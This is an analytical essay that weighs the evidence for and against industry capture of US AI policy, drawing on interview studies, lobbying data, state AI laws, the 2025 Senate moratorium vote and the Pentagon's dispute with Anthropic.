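For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024 about how the industry influences AI policy. They spoke to current and former congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. Most worked in the United States, and four interviews were with experts in Europe. The interviews were anonymous and lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Two of the researchers independently sorted the answers into categories.

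| Channel | What it involves | Interviews that named it, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering officials toward some problems and solutions | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners and panels | 13 |
| Academic capture | Funding researchers or giving them computing power | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding facts or releasing only favorable ones | 9 |
| Status | The prestige of executives and engineers | 7 |
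| Media capture | Influence over news coverage | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Campaign money, but also honors such as speaking invitations | 4 |

Most of the experts nevertheless didn't think companies had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI. They mainly feared weak rules or none. Only three interviews covered companies using AI policy against their competitors, which was Stigler's main concern.

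The counts reflect what worried the experts interviewed, not how much each channel changed policy. The interviewer showed them a list of possible channels before asking which ones mattered, which probably prompted some answers. None of the experts worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI, so the interviews lack accounts from the people doing the influencing. The interviews took place a year before Trump returned to office.

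*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 "mechanisms" of capture and reports 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The companies' most common justifications were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that the national interest requires lighter rules.

The result depends heavily on the choice of articles. Twenty-five came from a collection the researchers had assembled because the articles dealt with capture, and 40 percent of those mentioned lobbying. The other 75 came from a systematic search of Reuters stories, and 3 percent of those did. The categories are also hard to apply. Two people labeled each article separately, and before they discussed their disagreements, they had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had no mechanism in common for 35. Birhane and colleagues say they didn't try to measure how much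 capture occurs. Their list is more useful as a guide to what to look for than as evidence that policy has changed.

### The argument in four claims

The case that industry has captured US AI policy can be broken into four claims:

1. Companies with a stake in AI policy have privileged access to the people who write it.
2. Their access changes what the government does.
3. The changes favor the companies over the public.
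4. Nothing outside these relationships corrects the result.

The last claim matters because Carpenter and Moss say capture requires policy to favor the industry "consistently or repeatedly". A favorable policy that Congress or a court soon reversed wouldn't count as capture.

### Privileged access

The guest list for the White House lunch in September 2026 is good evidence of unequal access, because it included many executives and no union or civil rights group. Lobbying figures are further evidence. Wei and colleagues cite a count in which industry had hired 85 percent of the Washington lobbyists who worked on AI in 2023.

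But advocacy groups also claim to get results. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) takes some credit for three sections of the fiscal 2026 NDAA. It says it directly advocated for section 1513, on security standards for the AI that the Pentagon buys, and helped section 1533, on assessing the Pentagon's AI models, survive the final negotiations. It also says it helped shape the House and Senate versions of section 1535, which created the AI Futures Steering Committee.

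ARI's account offers a more plausible origin for that committee than NSCAI's 2020 draft does. It names the two provisions that negotiators combined, section 1626 of the Senate bill and section 235 of the House bill. Anyone can compare these with the final text, but that wouldn't show who wrote the provisions. ARI is also evaluating its own work, as NSCAI and the Cyberspace Solarium Commission did.

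If ARI's claims are true, companies don't have exclusive access, though they could still have much better access than everyone else. ARI's provisions were easy for the Armed Services Committees to accept because they were meant to help the Pentagon use AI more safely. A group that wanted the Pentagon to use much less AI would be a harder test of outside access.

### Whether access changes policy

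The strongest evidence of capture is the order that the White House put on hold in May 2026, reportedly after Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks objected. The hiring provision copied from NSCAI is strong evidence that a commission can change a law, but the companies represented on NSCAI had little to gain from how the Pentagon judges job applicants.

The main objection is that officials may already have agreed with the companies. The three men had allies inside the administration, and Trump had opposed strict AI rules since before his election. Stefanik, who helped put NSCAI's text into the defense bill, was also an ally of the commission from the start.

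Prior agreement doesn't rule out influence, however. Hall and Deardorff's theory suggests that help can matter even when it goes to allies. An official who already doubts an order may not try to stop it until Zuckerberg calls. Trump did order a voluntary review system in June, so the calls probably gave the companies some time and may have led to better terms for them.

Research on business influence over ordinary federal rules is mixed, according to *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026). Early studies found little sign that businesses had outsized influence through comments on draft rules. Later work by Yackee and others found that agencies do respond to comments, and that businesses sway the final rules more than other commenters do. More recently, Love examined 854 rules issued from 2017 to 2023 and found that the binding text didn't change in about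 two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a comment.

Tran and colleagues also did their own study of 2,664 comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information to test the idea of "information capture", in which companies gain control by burying regulators in technical material. They found little support for it in the comments. Among comments of equal length, those from businesses cited less evidence, while those from universities, governments and civil society groups contained significantly more research and legal sources.

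This is decent evidence against capture through public comments, but it is little evidence about private meetings, because a chief executive who can call the president has less need to submit a well-sourced comment.

### Companies and the public

It is easy to show that companies gained from some of these policies, but harder to show that the public lost. Wei and colleagues interviewed experts who together named 14 goals for AI regulation, and only preventing harm came up in most interviews. People who allege capture seldom say which of these goals they are using as their standard.

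The unpublished framework for reviewing AI models may be the best candidate for capture. Its secrecy favors the companies that know the rules, with no obvious benefit to the public. But it doesn't meet the standard that Carpenter and Moss set, because the administration decided not to publish the framework and nobody has shown that the companies asked for the secrecy.

In other cases, the companies' defenders reasonably reply that national security is a public benefit. If American chip factories protect the country against a blockade, the public gains along with the chipmakers.

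Whether the public gains enough depends on how likely the danger is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tax credit costs taxpayers $10 billion a year, and that losing access to Asian chips would cost the country $1 trillion. New American factories would prevent 30 percent of that loss, or $300 billion. If the chance of losing access is 2 percent a year, the protection is worth $6 billion a year and the public loses $4 billion. If the chance is 4 percent, the protection is worth $12 billion and the public gains $2 billion, though the companies receive the same $10 billion in both cases.

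So the companies only need officials to believe the 4 percent figure; they don't need to argue that their profits matter more than the public. Officials get many of these judgments about danger from commissions and forums, and some of the people making them have money at stake. That is a good reason to get a second opinion from people with no financial stake, but it isn't evidence that the higher number is wrong.

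### When the industry loses

Some facts suggest that the companies face few obstacles. The US still has no general federal law on the safety of advanced AI, and Trump revoked Biden's reporting requirement soon after taking office. Few outsiders can object to what executives tell officials in private, because outsiders usually don't find out about it.

Yet the industry has lost some important fights. In 2025 Senate Republicans put a measure to discourage states from regulating AI for ten years into a large tax and spending bill. By the time of the vote, the Senate version applied only to states that wanted money from a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure, Insurance Journal (2025) reports. Google and OpenAI had both called for Congress to take AI regulation out of the states' hands.

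Opponents of the proposed moratorium on enforcing state AI laws included 40 state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors and legislators from all 50 states, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now*. Republican Senators Marsha Blackburn and Ted Cruz agreed to shorten the moratorium to five years and exempt some state laws. Democratic Senator Maria Cantwell called this "just another giveaway to tech companies", as IAPP's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through* reports. Blackburn then abandoned the deal and joined Cantwell in proposing to remove the moratorium. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

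The 99–1 vote exaggerates how unpopular the moratorium was. Only Thom Tillis voted to keep it, so Cruz must have voted against it too, presumably because he could see that he had lost. Still, the companies failed to get what they wanted from a Congress whose majority had been ready to give it to them. Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* reports that nearly 100 state AI laws stayed in force and nearly 1,000 more proposals were pending.

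States have since passed stronger laws. California's, in force since January 2026, makes large AI developers publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) explains that, starting in January 2027, New York's law will allow only 72 hours for such reports, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois will be the first state to require yearly independent audits, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Under the September 2026 accord, by contrast, no company faces a legal penalty for skipping its audit.

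These states' new laws could also be captured. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that regulation tends over time to reflect what concentrated industries want, because they have more money and more reason to pay attention than the public does. But New York's rules apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, which spares smaller rivals. If large developers had designed the law to keep out competition, they would probably have put the burden on those rivals instead.

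In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents and safeguards (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, Axios reported. The investigation may not lead to any penalty, but it came within weeks of a White House event where Trump had praised both companies for policing themselves.

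The industry still opposes the state laws. Trump's December 2025 order and the override proposed in the House were aimed at them, but an executive order can't repeal a state law, and Congress hasn't passed the override. So the states seem to correct some of the industry's influence on AI regulation in general. They are less likely to do so for small defense provisions and unpublished agreements, which governors and attorneys general have less reason to notice.

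### Ordinary expertise

One rival explanation is that officials listen to companies because of their expertise. NSCAI's record fits this fairly well. Congress adopted many of its modest, practical proposals and rejected some of its most ambitious ones, which is usually a sensible way to treat expert advice. Wei and colleagues agree that some industry participation is unavoidable and useful.

When companies share their expertise, they also promote their interests. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues about a hearing where former senior officials spoke for a cryptocurrency exchange. The officials gave "a mix of genuinely helpful information" and points that served the company's goals. A listener who isn't an expert may not be able to tell the two apart.

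Universities supplied more research in the comments that Tran and colleagues studied, so one might also expect officials who mainly wanted evidence to spend more time with them. But university researchers can't see inside the companies' unreleased models, and some of the most useful facts are unpublished. The companies therefore have knowledge that the government needs, and they can choose how much of it to share. Officials with their own technical staff and access to the models would depend less on what the companies choose to share.

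### A security establishment that steers the industry

The government may also be using the companies. Stigler allowed for this, writing that a state can single out an industry "to be used for alien purposes". *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) argues that proposals for AI regulation rarely consider "the regulator itself as the threat".

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is the best evidence for this view. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, and the two then disagreed about how the military could use Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon wouldn't use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). When talks failed,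 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which kept defense contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two legal powers. In August 2026 Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, called the designation before her "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The Pentagon could still stop buying Claude (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*), but it couldn't tell contractors to give up unrelated business with Anthropic. On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by 2 to 1. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon had sufficient grounds to see a national security risk in keeping Claude in its systems.

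A captured Pentagon would hardly have done this to one of the country's leading AI companies. The threat may also affect companies that never go to court, since any supplier can now see what might happen if it refuses the department's terms.

The case is limited evidence about the whole industry. Anthropic's competitors could expect to gain from its exclusion, so the Pentagon wasn't necessarily acting against AI companies in general. Four days after Anthropic lost in the appeals court, its chief executive signed the accord at the White House. The government was punishing the company over how the military could use its model, while letting it and its rivals police their own safety. So the government can steer on some questions and industry on others.

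Critics who fear an arms race worry that if American officials treat AI as a race, China will do the same, and both countries will take risks that neither would take alone. Even Schmidt has joined such a warning. The danger would be just as great if generals had come up with the idea of a race without any influence from industry.

Wei and colleagues report that companies regularly tell policymakers to avoid regulation so that the United States can win an "AI arms race" with China. But defense officials and members of Congress have their own reasons to worry about China, so removing the companies' money from forums and think tanks would probably weaken the race framing only a little.

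### A divided industry

The last rival explanation is that AI companies disagree too much to capture US AI policy. Microsoft and Nvidia took opposite sides on chip exports. OpenAI supported the oversight order that Musk and Zuckerberg helped to stop. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that technology companies have seldom lobbied in recent decades for rules that would keep out competitors. It also predicts that many other special interests would compete for influence over any central AI regulator.

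Disagreement among AI companies doesn't rule out capture. In Stigler's trucking example, the railroads fought the trucking industry and partly won, at the public's expense. He also noticed that politics changes who wins within an industry. Under the first oil import quotas, the smallest refiners received quotas equal to 11.4 percent of the oil they processed each day, while the largest received only 3.8 percent. One group of AI companies could likewise capture a policy over the objections of another. Nvidia's campaign against the GAIN AI Act comes close, since there was both intent and action, and Congress dropped the provision, but whether the public was worse off is still disputed.

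Companies that disagree about exports can still agree that they want fewer rules. Carpenter and Moss expect this, because deregulation lowers costs for every company, while a barrier to entry helps some and hurts others. Division among companies therefore makes capture through barriers to entry less likely, but does little to prevent corrosive capture, which weakens regulation. Not every company always opposes regulation, since OpenAI supported the May order. But according to Wei and colleagues, companies that support regulation in public are often less supportive in private.

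### A commission with nothing to gain

Whether this amounts to capture depends heavily on the definition. Suppose Congress instead fills NSCAI with 15 people who have no current or future financial stake in AI, such as retired judges, military historians and professors without company funding. After two years of study, they recommend exactly what the real commission did, down to the 40 percent tax credit and the $32 billion a year for research. Congress then adopts the same parts it did in reality.

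| Account | Is the result still capture? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Stigler | Probably | Chipmakers still gain, and he infers a policy's purpose from its effects |
| Carpenter and Moss | Not on these facts | No company has acted to cause a shift away from the public interest |
| Kwak | Possibly | The panel could have absorbed the industry's views without being paid |
| Wei and colleagues | Only if industry influence reached the panel or Congress some other way, and the public lost | They require both industry influence and a result against the public interest |

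Under Stigler's approach, the policy would look captured because the companies would benefit, even though nobody involved in writing the recommendations wanted to help them. Under Kwak's account, the answer depends on whom the panel socialized with. If the professors had spent the two years going to dinners with founders they admired, they might have come to share the founders' view of China without noticing. Carpenter and Moss would ask whether the founders had invited the professors for that purpose.

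If people with no stake would have recommended the same things as the real commission, the commissioners' investments, however large, made no difference to the text. Any commissioners who hoped to profit would still have had a motive, and perhaps a conflict of interest, but this wouldn't have changed the policy.

No such panel existed, but NSCAI's records allow a rough version of the test. The commission divided its early work among groups by subject. Someone could check whether proposals from groups led by people with large technology investments would have sent more money to companies than proposals from other groups. The subjects would explain part of any difference, since a group on research funding will recommend more spending than a group on ethics. Drafts on the same subject from before and after an executive joined the discussion would be better evidence.
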